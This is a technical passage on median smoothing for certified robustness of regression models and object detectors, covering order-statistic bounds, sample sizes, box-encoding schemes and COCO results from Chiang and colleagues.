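More noise usually spreads the outputs more. For normal outputs, the interval is ±ε·(s/σ), so the effect of changing σ depends on how the ratio s/σ changes. In a linear model, the spread s is exactly proportional to σ, so changing σ has no effect on the certificate. In a nonlinear model, increasing σ can narrow or widen the interval. If doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the spread from 5 pixels to 8, the interval narrows from ±7.2 to ±5.8 pixels. If the spread rises to 12 instead, the interval widens to ±8.6.

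A narrower interval may not be worth having if the noise has destroyed information the model needs. Cohen and colleagues found that the best noise level for their ImageNet classifiers rose with the radius they wanted to certify. It was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, 0.5 for radii of 1 and 2, and 1.0 for a radius of 3, where only 12% of images were still certifiably correct. Users of a regression model also have to choose a noise level, but they must decide how much accuracy to give up for a narrower interval as well.

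The tolerable noise level also depends on resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that noise with σ = 0.5 obscures a 56 × 56 picture much more than a 224 × 224 version, and they infer that larger images allow larger certified radii. The difference arises because averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels in the larger version cuts the noise to a quarter. But enlarging a picture fourfold in each dimension also quadruples the ℓ2 norm of the same visible change, so the larger radius does not necessarily cover a more visible attack.

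A base model trained only on clean images may fail on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on images with noise of the same level σ. Chiang and colleagues avoided retraining by putting a denoiser in front of the detector. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser can count as part of the base model. If denoising makes the outputs vary less, the interval narrows with no change to σ. *FS-IQA* (2025), a paper on image quality scores, also describes denoising before the model runs as a way to offset the performance that median smoothing loses to noise.

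The proof assumes the same noise at the clean and the attacked input, so it does not directly allow σ to be chosen separately for each input, with more noise for images that tolerate it. An attacker could change the choice of σ along with the image. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) handles this by applying median smoothing to the choice of σ. Noise of one fixed level is added to many copies of the image, a separate network outputs a σ for each copy, and the classifier uses the median. The percentile bound then limits how far an attack can move that median, and the classifier's own certificate has to account for every σ within that limit.

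## Computing the bound from a finite number of noisy runs

The percentile bound depends on the true percentiles of the outputs under noise, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. In practice, one runs the base model n times on independently drawn noise and sorts the outputs. The k-th smallest output, K_k, is the k-th order statistic.

With 2,000 runs and shifted percentiles at 7.5% and 92.5%, a valid certificate takes its lower bound from below the 150th sorted value and its upper bound from above the 1,851st, where failure is rare. A sample percentile falls above or below the true one about equally often, so the 150th and 1,851st values themselves would each fail as a bound nearly half the time.

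### The binomial rule

Let U = Q_x(p₊) be the true upper bound. The order statistic K_k is too low only if at least k of the n outputs lie below U. By the definition of a percentile, each output lies below U with probability at most p₊. The number of such outputs therefore follows a binomial distribution, at worst Bin(n, p₊), the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability p₊. This gives

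P(K_k ≥ U) ≥ P(Bin(n, p₊) ≤ k − 1).

The certificate uses the smallest k for which the right-hand side is at least the confidence level c. For the true lower bound L = Q_x(p₋), K_j is low enough if at least j outputs are at or below L, so

P(K_j ≤ L) ≥ P(Bin(n, p₋) ≥ j),

and the certificate uses the largest j that passes. When the smoothed output is the median, the two ranks mirror each other, with j = n + 1 − k.

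For the ten steering angles at ε/σ = 1, the ninth-smallest value, 2.6°, has only a 49% chance of being at or above the true 84th percentile. Even the largest value, 14.0°, has only an 82% chance.

The rule requires no assumption about the outputs' range or tails. An output of a billion that occurs once in a million runs made the average impossible to bound, but here it counts as just one value above U.

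Chiang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, in which the sum of binomial probabilities runs from 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1. This can't be right, because with a single run (n = k = 1) their sum equals p₊. For the 90th percentile, that would give the output a 90% chance of being at or above the percentile, when the correct figure is 10%. The rule derived above agrees with the one that *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) attributes to the statistician Samuel Wilks.

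### The ranks for 2,000 runs

For their object detector, Chiang and colleagues used n = 2,000 and ε/σ = 1.44, and required 99.999% confidence for each bound. The exact binomial calculation gives the 102nd and 1,899th values as the bounds. Each fails with a probability of 7.4 in a million, below the limit of 10 in a million. For the 103rd and 1,898th values, the probability is 11.3 in a million, which exceeds the limit. The printed formula would give the 1,898th value instead of the 1,899th, so its mistake barely matters at this sample size.

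If the 99.999% confidence must hold for both ends of the interval together, each end may fail at most 5 times in a million, so the ranks become the 101st and 1,900th.

The table shows how the sample size affects the result at ε/σ = 1.44, with 99.999% confidence for each bound. The third column gives the typical interval for the box edge, assuming its outputs are normally distributed with a spread of 5 pixels. The last column gives the largest budget for which the sample can certify the median.

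| Noisy runs n | Order statistics used | Interval for the box edge | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd and 199th | ±12.0 pixels | 1.59σ |
| 1,000 | 42nd and 959th | ±8.7 pixels | 2.28σ |
| 2,000 | 102nd and 1,899th | ±8.2 pixels | 2.53σ |
| 10,000 | about 640th and 9,361st | ±7.6 pixels | 3.05σ |
| 100,000 | about 7,141st and 92,860th | ±7.3 pixels | 3.68σ |
| No limit | true 7.5% and 92.5% levels | ±7.2 pixels | none |

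Sampling error adds about 1 pixel on each side with 2,000 runs and 0.1 pixels with 100,000. For the average of the same outputs, it adds 28 pixels on each side even with 100,000 runs.

### The largest budget a sample can certify

As the budget grows, p₊ approaches 1 and the required rank moves towards n. The last candidate for the upper bound is the largest output, K_n, which fails if all n outputs lie below U. This can happen with probability p₊ⁿ, so a finite bound requires

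p₊ⁿ ≤ 1 − c.

For the median, p₊ = Φ(ε/σ), and the largest certifiable budget is

ε_max = σΦ⁻¹((1 − c)^(1/n)).

With n = 2,000 and c = 99.999%, (1 − c)^(1/n) is 0.99426, so the budget cannot exceed 2.53σ, which is 0.63 at σ = 0.25. With 100 runs, the number Bahari and colleagues used for pedestrian paths, the maximum budget at the same confidence would be 1.23σ. For a larger budget, the sample gives no finite upper bound, even if every output was identical. The only upper bound is then a natural limit on the output, such as the edge of the image.

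Engineers call this condition Wilks' formula. According to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), the German nuclear safety institute introduced it to their field in the early 1990s. In its best-known case, the largest of 59 measurements exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

More runs raise the limit very slowly. At 99.999% confidence, a budget of 2σ needs at least 501 runs, 3σ about 8,500 and 4σ about 364,000. Cohen and colleagues derived the same formula for classifiers and wrote that 4σ needs roughly 100,000 runs at 99.9% confidence, but the formula gives about 218,000. With 100,000 runs, the limit is only 3.8σ.

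A budget just under the limit is rarely a good choice, because a single outlier then determines the bound. The limit is lower for percentiles far from the median. For the 90th percentile, 2,000 runs certify budgets only up to 1.25σ, and a budget of 1.44σ needs about 3,500 runs.

### Many outputs at once

Each bound holds for every perturbation within the budget, so they all hold at once, and the theorem needs no adjustment for a model with several outputs. Only the probabilities of sampling error add up. Chiang and colleagues compute ten bounds per box, an upper and a lower one for each of the four coordinates and the class label. If each bound fails with probability at most 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1 in 10,000.

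This way of adding failure probabilities is called the union bound or Bonferroni correction. It is valid however strongly the outputs depend on one another, so all the outputs can share the same noisy runs. To keep the total failure probability over m bounds at 1 − c, each bound is given a failure probability of (1 − c)/m. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the correction to class probabilities, and Zhang and Frank split their failure probability between estimates of the variance and the gradient.

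The correction loosens percentile bounds only slightly. An image with 100 possible boxes has 1,000 bounds, so 99.999% confidence for the whole image requires each bound to fail at most once in 100 million times. With 2,000 runs, the ranks move from the 102nd and 1,899th to the 88th and 1,913th. The interval for the box edge widens from ±8.2 to ±8.5 pixels, and the largest budget falls from 2.53σ to 2.36σ.

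### The error in the reported median

The theorem bounds the true median at the attacked input, but the deployed system reports a sample median. Chiang and colleagues take the 1,000th of the 2,000 sorted outputs. A rule from *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) places the true median between the 901st and 1,100th values with 99.999% confidence. For the box edge, that range extends about 0.6 pixels on either side of the sample median.

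Under attack, this error can push the reported number out of the interval. Suppose an attack of full length moves the true median exactly to U. The sample median then lands above U about half the time. The estimated upper bound is usually somewhat above U too, so the interval may still contain the sample median, but the 99.999% confidence does not apply to that outcome.

The calculation can allow for this error in advance. With 99.999% probability, the 1,000th of 2,000 outputs is no higher than the true 54.7th percentile at the input used for the runs. Bounding that percentile instead of the 50th is equivalent to adding about 0.12σ to the budget, and the lower end needs almost the same allowance. At ε/σ = 1.44, the ranks become roughly the 76th and 1,925th, and the interval for the box edge grows to about ±8.9 pixels. Four estimates can now fail instead of two, so the total failure probability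 is at most 4 in 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in classifiers. Their prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and an attack just inside the certified radius can make it abstain often. They suggest certifying a radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead. A sample median never abstains, so if an attack leaves the outputs split almost evenly between pixels 100 and 300, the reported edge can jump from one to the other between calls.

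Everyday predictions can use far fewer runs than the one-time computation of the bounds, but a median then needs a larger allowance. Cohen and colleagues used fewer runs for prediction on ImageNet, where a prediction from 100 runs took 0.15 seconds. For a median from 100 runs, the allowance at 99.999% confidence grows from 0.12σ to about 0.5σ.

### Cost and ways to reduce it

Sorting takes almost no time, so nearly all of the computing time goes to the n model runs per input. Chiang and colleagues report that their smoothed detector takes 2,000 times as much computation as the original. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured for an ImageNet classifier, 2,000 runs would take about 2.2 seconds. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Newer regression certificates need no less computation, and Zhang and Frank use 10,000 runs.

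Most work on reducing this number concerns classifiers, whose certificates require estimating only one probability, the winning class's share of the vote. The results carry over directly to regression if the user fixes a threshold beforehand. For example, to certify that the median steering angle stays below 5° at ε/σ = 1.44, one only needs to show that more than 92.5% of the outputs are below 5°. Computing an interval without a preset threshold requires the order statistics.

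The simplest way to use fewer runs is to accept a weaker certificate. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer runs commonly reduced the certified radius by about 20%. They tested only image classifiers, but the table above shows a similar pattern for the median. Going from 100,000 runs to 1,000 widens the interval from ±7.3 to ±8.7 pixels, about 19%.

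Another approach is to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, does this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that all hold simultaneously, however long the sampling continues. Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every run would be invalid, because each check adds another chance of error. One version of the method updates the interval only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and gives that update a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the allowed failure probability. These shares sum to 1 over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

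On CIFAR-10 classifiers, Voráček's best method needed an average of 531 runs to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. Most of the reduction comes from easy cases. Narrowing the class probability to an interval of width 0.01 still took about 200,000 runs.

Other methods give up part of the guarantee or the black-box setting. The guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues' one-run stand-in holds only on average, but they also tested a version that runs the full certificate whenever the stand-in rejects an image. This version certified 72% of ImageNet images, slightly more than the full certificate alone, but it reduced the average number of runs by only 60%, to 779. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network,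 which makes certification nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* (2026) trains a separate estimator to predict the certified radius. All three methods are for classifiers.

Statistical tools for early stopping already exist for percentiles. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) derives confidence sequences for any percentile of any distribution and applies them to choosing the option with the best median or other percentile. For the box edge after 2,000 runs, the formula gives roughly the 64th and 1,937th values, or about ±9.3 pixels instead of ±8.2. In exchange for this wider interval, the operator could stop earlier if the interval was already narrow enough, or keep sampling if it was not.

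## Turning a changing list of boxes into fixed numbers

The percentile bound applies to a model that returns the same quantities in every run, such as one steering angle. An object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy run to the next, so there is no fixed "third box" to take the median of. Chiang and colleagues therefore add a step that puts the boxes into numbered slots. A poor choice of slots can ruin the certificate even when the detector finds every object in every run.

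### What a detector returns

For each object, a detector reports a box, a class label such as "person" or "car", and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object. Four numbers, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of two opposite corners of the box.

The detector produces many more boxes than it reports. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes this raw output as a list of k candidates, each with a score and four corner coordinates. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives k as 25,200 for YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Most candidates are background or near-duplicates, and a filter called non-maximum suppression removes them. It first discards every candidate with a score below a threshold. It then reports the highest-scoring candidate, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats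 this until no candidates remain. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

In both parts of the filter, a small change in score can abruptly change the output. With a threshold of 0.25, a box whose score varies between 0.24 and 0.26 appears in some noisy runs and not in others. If two candidates for the same person score 0.90 and 0.89, a little noise can reverse their order, and the reported box switches from one to the other.

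Chiang and colleagues treat the whole pipeline as the base model f. A noisy image passes through the denoiser, the detector with its filter, and an encoder that writes the final list of boxes into a vector of fixed length, so the certificate covers all three stages. One could instead smooth the raw candidates, which already have a fixed number and order. But users see only the boxes that survive the filter, and it is hard to determine which ones survive for every combination of values inside the certified intervals.

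Each slot in the vector has five entries, four for the box's corners and one for its label, stored as a number. If a run returns fewer boxes than there are slots, the encoder fills the remaining slots with ∞. This padding works with percentiles but not with averages, because a single ∞ makes an average infinite.

### Sorting the boxes

The encoder sorts the boxes before copying them into the vector, because keeping the detector's order would mix up the objects. Chiang and colleagues tried sorting by objectness score and by the location of each box's centre. For location, they sorted vertically and then horizontally, and they report that horizontal position seems to be more informative. The example below sorts only from left to right.

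Suppose an image 416 pixels wide shows a person, with a box from pixel 170 to 230, and a car, with a box from 300 to 400. In every noisy run, the detector finds both objects and draws the same two boxes. In 10% of runs, it also mistakes a shadow at the left, from 20 to 60, for a dog. The table shows how this affects the boxes' left edges.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of runs | 170 (person) | 300 (car) | ∞ |
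| 10% of runs | 20 (dog) | 170 (person) | 300 (car) |
| Median | 170 | 300 | ∞ |
| Certified interval at ε/σ = 1.44 | 20 to 170 | 170 to 300 | 300 to ∞ |

The medians are correct, but the certificates are useless. In slot 1, the left edge could be as high as 170 and the right edge as low as 60, so the worst box within the bounds does not overlap the person. The car's certificate is no better, even though the false box is far from the car.

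An attack within the budget could make the false box appear in up to 56% of runs, rather than 10%. The three medians would then be 20, 170 and 300, and the smoothed detector would report a dog, a person and a car. Both real objects are on the list whether or not the attack succeeds. The certificate fails only because it applies to slots in the list, and the objects have moved to different slots.

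At ε/σ = 1.44, the true bounds are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, so a shift in fewer than 7.5% of runs does no harm. Estimating the bounds from 2,000 runs reduces this tolerance, because the estimates are the 102nd and 1,899th sorted values. The 102nd left edge in slot 1 is still 170 if the dog appears in 101 runs, but if it appears in 102 runs, or 5.1%, that edge is 20 and the certificate is lost.

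The limit applies to each direction separately. An extra box at the left moves smaller numbers into the later slots, while a missed box moves larger numbers, or ∞, into them. A false dog in 4% of runs and a missed person in another 4% therefore stay within the limit, but two false boxes at the left, each in a separate 3% of runs, together exceed it. In a cluttered scene, ten false boxes that each appear independently in 1% of runs shift the slots behind them in almost 10% of runs. With left-to-right order, objects on the right of the picture are affected most, since every unstable box to their left can displace them.

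Sorting by score would help in this example, because false boxes tend to have low scores and would come after the real ones. But real objects with similar scores can swap places. If the person scores 0.91 and the car 0.90, and noise reverses their order in 10% of runs, the left edge in both slots has a certified interval of 170 to 300. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, sorting by location usually gave better results.

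### Binning and the edges of bins

Chiang and colleagues divide the boxes into bins, and the encoder sorts and pads each bin separately so that an extra box in one bin has no effect on the others. They bin by label, location, or both. To bin by location, they divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and assign each box to the cell that contains its centre.

Binning by label gives the person and the car a bin each, so their left edges are 170 and 300 in every run and both certified intervals have zero width. Only the first slot of the dog bin remains uncertain, with an interval from 20 to ∞. If the detector had mistaken the shadow for a second person, label bins would not have helped, but the grid would have, because the centres of the three boxes, at pixels 40, 200 and 350, are in different columns. Combining the two kinds of bin protects against both mistakes and performed best in the experiments.

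The grid creates a new problem for objects near its lines. In a 416-pixel image, the first vertical line is at about pixel 139. Suppose a person's centre is at pixel 137 on average and noise moves it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. In about 37% of runs, the centre crosses the line and leaves the person's slot in the left cell empty. The slot's upper bound is therefore infinite, even though the detector found the person every time. Each crossing also moves a box from one cell to the next, which can shift every later slot in both cells.

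With the same 5-pixel spread, a centre has to be at least about 8 pixels from a line to cross it in fewer than 5% of runs. If centres were spread evenly over a square image, about 15% of objects would be closer than that to one of the four lines. Using larger cells would reduce the number of lines but put more boxes in each cell, which would cause more shifting inside it.

An object can disappear from the smoothed output even without an attack. If a person's centre lies where four cells meet, each cell may receive the box in only a quarter of the runs. All four medians are then ∞, and the smoothed detector misses the person. Label bins can cause the same failure. If the detector labels a vehicle "car" in 40% of runs, "truck" in 35% and "bus" in 25%, no bin receives the box in a majority of runs, so the vehicle disappears.

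### What an infinite bound means

A box fills all five entries of its slot at once, so the bounds indicate whether an attack can empty or fill the slot. With 2,000 runs at ε/σ = 1.44, there are three cases:

- If the slot holds a box in at least 1,899 runs, every upper bound is finite, and no attack within the budget can empty it.
- If it holds a box in at most 101 runs, every lower bound is infinite, and no attack within the budget can put a box there.
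- Anywhere in between, the lower bounds are finite and the upper bounds infinite, so the certificate rules out neither outcome.

In their example images, Chiang and colleagues draw a red cross over a reported box if the bounds allow it to disappear or change label. A box that appears in 90% of noisy runs gets a cross, because an attack could in principle reduce that share to 44%.

An infinite upper bound does not prove that the object can vanish, because the bound is computed for the worst possible base model. The object may also have moved to another slot, like the person on the grid line. A finite upper bound guarantees only that the slot will hold some box. In the example without bins, slot 2 is never empty, but its bounds allow the person to take the car's place. Showing that the same object stays also requires narrow intervals for the corners.

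The encoder should clip only the coordinates of real boxes to the image. If it clipped every entry, ∞ would become 416, and an object that might go undetected would seem to have a finite certificate.

### Boxes and labels that no run produced

Each entry of a slot has its own median, so the smoothed box can mix coordinates from different runs. For example, if three runs return left and right edges of (0, 10), (5, 6) and (8, 20), the median left edge is 5 and the median right edge is 10. The smoothed box is then (5, 10), which no run returned.

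The mixture is always a proper box. Each run's left edge is at or to the left of its right edge, and sorting preserves this order, so the median left edge cannot exceed the median right edge. If more than half of the runs return exactly the same box, all the medians equal its coordinates and no mixing occurs.

Without such a majority, the result may be a box around nothing. Suppose a misaligned slot holds three different objects, each in a third of the runs:

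| | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent |
|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0 to 10 | 50 to 60 |
| Object B | 50 to 60 | 0 to 10 |
| Object C | 100 to 110 | 100 to 110 |
| Median box | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 |

The median box takes its horizontal position from B and its vertical position from A, and it overlaps none of the three. The certified intervals for its corners are still valid but obviously too wide to be useful. Someone who sees only the reported box can't see how wide those intervals are.

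Labels have a further problem because their numbers have no meaningful order. Suppose 1 means person, 2 means bicycle and 3 means car, and a slot is "person" in 40% of runs, "bicycle" in 20% and "car" in 40%. The median label is 2, so the smoothed detector reports a bicycle, the least common of the three. Swapping the numbers for bicycle and car would change the answer to "car", even though the detector's behaviour is the same.

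Chiang and colleagues count a label as certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. This rule excludes the bicycle above, whose bounds run from 1 to 3. The numbering still affects which labels pass. "Person" has the lowest number, so every disagreement lies above it, and it must appear in at least 1,899 of the 2,000 runs. "Bicycle" can pass with as few as 1,798 if the other runs split evenly between lower and higher numbers.

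Label bins remove this problem, since every box in a bin has the same label. Disagreement about the label then appears as an empty slot instead of a wrong answer.

### Matching boxes to a reference

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues described the detection part as "various tricks", and another found the motivation for the encoding unclear. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one encoding to another, because any fixed encoding produces valid bounds. A better one only makes the bounds narrower. Chiang and colleagues suggest learning the encoding from data as future work. A learned encoder would keep the guarantee as long as its parameters stayed fixed after training, because it would be part of f.

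Progress since then has been slow. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage and lists the varying number of boxes, matching and non-maximum suppression among the obstacles. It discusses only one smoothing method for detectors, median smoothing.

Matching boxes to a reference instead of using bins would prevent most shifts, but it would break the proof. One could run the detector once on the image without noise, then fill slot 1 of every noisy run with the box that overlaps the first reference box most. The theorem compares the same function f at the clean and attacked inputs, but here the encoder would depend on the reference, which the attacker can change.

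When the reference boxes come from the unprotected base detector, the certificate can fail completely. Suppose every noisy run returns the person at 170 and the car at 300, and the first reference box is the person. All 2,000 runs then put 170 into slot 1, and the certified interval has zero width. But a tiny perturbation might make the base detector miss the person and return only the car. Slot 1 would then hold 300 in every run, far outside the interval, even if the noisy runs still returned the same boxes.

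A reference that does not depend on the image, such as the crude 3 × 3 grid, avoids this failure. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) let the reference depend on the input. They treat the entire output as a single point and measure the distance between outputs. For boxes, the distance is 1 − IoU, which is 0 for identical boxes and 1 for boxes that do not overlap. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

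The proof first holds the clean centre fixed. The distance from that centre to a noisy output is a single number, so the percentile argument gives a radius R such that, under any attack within the budget, more than half of the noisy outputs lie within R of the clean centre. The attacked input has its own centre, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of its noisy outputs. The radius of this ball is at most R, because the ball of radius R around the clean centre also contains at least half of them. The probabilities of the two balls add up to more than 100%, so the balls must share an output. That output is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

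The guarantee thus still holds when the reference moves under attack, but the bound doubles to 2R. Finding the exact centre is too hard in practice, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the bound to 3R. They estimate R from fresh noisy runs. An advantage of choosing an existing output is that the smoothed box is always one that some run returned, so its corners come from the same prediction.

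They tested the method on a face detector, counting a missing box as zero overlap. With ε/σ = 2 and budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, the median certified distance over 50 images stayed below 0.2, so for a typical image the box under attack is certified to have an IoU of at least 80% with the clean one. This result required a very steady detector, because at these settings R is roughly the fifth-largest of 10,000 distances, and missing the face in even five runs would make the certificate worthless.

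The experiment used one box per image, which makes matching easy. *COMMIT*, a method for certifying vehicle detectors, also avoids the matching problem by predicting a single box for the vehicle in front (*COMMIT*, 2024). For several objects, center smoothing would need a distance between whole lists, such as the total mismatch between their boxes under the best pairing. The false dog in 10% of runs would then loosen the certificate again, this time for the whole image.

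Liu and colleagues avoid slots by checking one object at a time. They count an object as detected if any box in the list has the right label and overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. They estimate ranges for all the raw candidates, then check whether non-maximum suppression could cause the object to be missed anywhere within those ranges. With 37,000 samples per object, they can state with 98% confidence that a random perturbation makes the object disappear at most 2% of the time. This guarantee applies to the unmodified detector but does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

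Their definition of detection would also work with smoothing, because whether a run detects a given object is a yes-or-no question and an attacker cannot move the true box. If more than 92.5% of noisy runs detect the object, then at ε/σ = 1.44 more than half will still detect it under any attack within the budget. Shifts, bin edges and mixed medians would not affect this certificate. Like any check against the true box, though, it would work only on labelled images.

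## Results for object detection on photographs

The certificate for a slot gives an interval for each of the box's four coordinates. Chiang and colleagues checked whether every box within those intervals would still count as a correct detection, using the hand-drawn boxes in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They proved that their smoothed detector keeps an average precision of at least about 4% under any attack within the budget. Without an attack, the smoothed detector scores 32% and the original detector scores 49%.

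### The worst box within the bounds

A box counts as certifiably correct if its label is certified and every box within the bounds has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. It is enough to check the 16 boxes whose coordinates are each at the lower or upper end of their interval.

To see why, suppose the left edge of a predicted box moves right while the other three edges stay fixed. As long as the edge is to the left of the true box, the move removes only area outside the true box, so the IoU rises. Once the edge passes the true left edge, the move also cuts into the overlap. If the overlap is w pixels wide, a small step t removes a fraction t/w of it. The union loses a smaller fraction because it includes the whole predicted box, which is at least w pixels wide. The IoU therefore falls.

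The IoU peaks when the left edge is in the correct place and drops on either side, so its lowest value on any interval is at one of the two ends. The same holds for the other three edges. Starting from any box within the bounds, one can therefore move each coordinate to its worse end without raising the IoU, and reach one of the 16 combinations of ends. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) reach the same result from the derivatives of the IoU in *Verification for Object Detection*, later retitled *VerifIoU*. (This is Noémie Cohen, not the Jeremy Cohen of the smoothing theorem.) The one exception is that if the intervals for the left and right edges touch, the box can shrink to zero width, and the worst-case IoU is 0.

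Suppose the true box around a person is 100 by 100 pixels, the median box matches it exactly, and each edge has a certified interval of ±8.2 pixels, as in the earlier example with 2,000 runs. Moving all four edges inwards by 8.2 pixels leaves a box with sides of 83.6 pixels and an IoU of 0.70. Moving them all outwards gives an IoU of 0.74, and sliding the whole box diagonally gives 0.73. The minimum is 0.70, so the detection passes.

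If the median box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the minimum drops to 0.59. The worst box now has both side edges shifted to the right and the top and bottom edges moved inwards. The method checks all 16 boxes because which one is worst depends on the detector's error.

Small objects are much harder to certify. With the same ±8.2 pixels, a square object needs sides of at least 56 pixels to pass, even if the median box is perfect.

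Checking the corners also ignores how the edges move together. If noise only slides a box sideways, its left and right edges move by the same amount, and an attack may be unable to make the box narrower. The certificate still allows for a narrower box because it bounds each coordinate separately.

### Certified precision, recall and average precision

A detector's precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct, and its recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Lowering the objectness threshold keeps more boxes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the objectness threshold varies. All the COCO figures below use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

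Chiang and colleagues define the certified versions as

certified recall = certifiably correct detections / true objects,

certified precision = certifiably correct detections / largest possible number of reported boxes.

The second denominator allows for false boxes that an attack might add. The paper describes it as a count of all "certifiably non-empty" slots, which would normally mean slots that no attack can empty. That count would be too small, because the denominator should include every slot that an attack could fill. The published results are consistent with this larger count.

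At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the best version of the smoothed detector reports about 23 boxes for every 100 true objects, and 21 of them are correct. Of those 21, about 11 are certifiably correct. An attack could raise the number of reported boxes to at most 38. Certified recall is therefore 11.4% and certified precision is 29.7%, compared with 20.9% recall and 91.9% precision without an attack.

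To compute certified AP, Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation at thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and add up the area under the resulting steps. The first threshold contributes 11.4% × 29.7%, or 3.4 percentage points, and the other four together add about 0.8. More than half of the correct detections at the first threshold are certified, but certified AP is 13% of clean AP because the possible false boxes lower the certified precision.

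### The COCO experiment

Chiang and colleagues used a YOLOv3 base detector that other researchers had trained on COCO, and did not retrain it. They put a denoiser in front of it, set σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, and ran 2,000 noisy copies of each image through both. The table gives AP and certified AP for each way of sorting and binning the boxes.

| Bins | Sorted by score | Sorted by location | Sorted by location, no denoiser |
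|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% | 5.85% / 0.14% |
| Label | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% | 8.58% / 0.32% |
| Location | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% | 8.03% / 0.32% |
| Location and label | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% | 9.49% / 0.44% |

YOLOv3 alone has an AP of 48.66%, and even the best smoothed version loses a third of that before any attack. Most of the loss comes from missed objects. The smoothed detector finds 38% of the objects at the lowest threshold, while the original must find at least 49% at some threshold, because AP cannot exceed the highest recall. If the 48.66% comes from a full precision–recall curve, the coarse five-step sum also explains part of the gap, but a finer curve over the same range of recall could add only about 3 points.

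Binning more than triples certified AP, from 1.24% to 4.18%, with no change to the detector or the noise. Much of the loss in certified AP without binning therefore comes from boxes changing slots, not from the detector failing to detect objects.

The same effect appears at individual thresholds. Without bins, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 cuts certified recall from 6.9% to 3.8% when boxes are sorted by location, because the extra low-scoring boxes appear in some runs but not others and push the stable ones into other slots. Sorting by score puts the low-scoring boxes at the end of the list, so lowering the threshold raises certified recall slightly, from 6.5% to 7.0%. Even with both kinds of bins, sorting by score certifies more objects at the lowest threshold (16.0% against 14.7%), although sorting by location has the higher certified AP.

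Some of the certified figures for sorting by location are slightly too low. The published sums match the detailed results only if a fall in certified recall counts as negative area. But the bound at a stricter threshold still holds when a looser threshold gives a worse result, so nothing should be subtracted. Without the subtraction, the four values with the denoiser become 1.45%, 3.45%, 2.85% and 4.21%.

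### The denoiser and the choice of detector

The denoiser has the largest effect of any component in the experiment. Removing it cuts AP from 32.04% to 9.49% and certified AP from 4.18% to 0.44%. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels out of 255, which YOLOv3 was not trained to handle.

A better denoiser might therefore help, and diffusion models have since given strong results for classifiers. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2025) describes their value for other tasks as largely unexplored. It tested image classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, but not object detection, and it measured resistance to particular attacks without computing certificates. Denoising with little noise left performance on clean images almost unchanged but did not stop the stronger attacks. A lot of noise was enough to stop them, but performance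 fell by 14–33% on three of the tasks and by up to 57% on depth estimation. In one example, the denoiser changed a picture of a boat so much that the boat disappeared from the segmentation map. A detector would also miss such an object, and the median would not recover it if this happened in most noisy runs.

Chiang and colleagues also smoothed two other detectors, with the best combination of sorting and binning.

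| Base detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing and only slightly less accurate afterwards, but their certified AP is about 60% lower. The certificate depends only on how the outputs vary under noise, so these detectors must have produced boxes that varied more from run to run, or more occasional false boxes. Neither the original nor the smoothed AP shows this, so anyone choosing a base detector for smoothing should compare certificates directly.

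### What happens as the budget grows

Another experiment varied the budget while keeping the objectness threshold at 0.8. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

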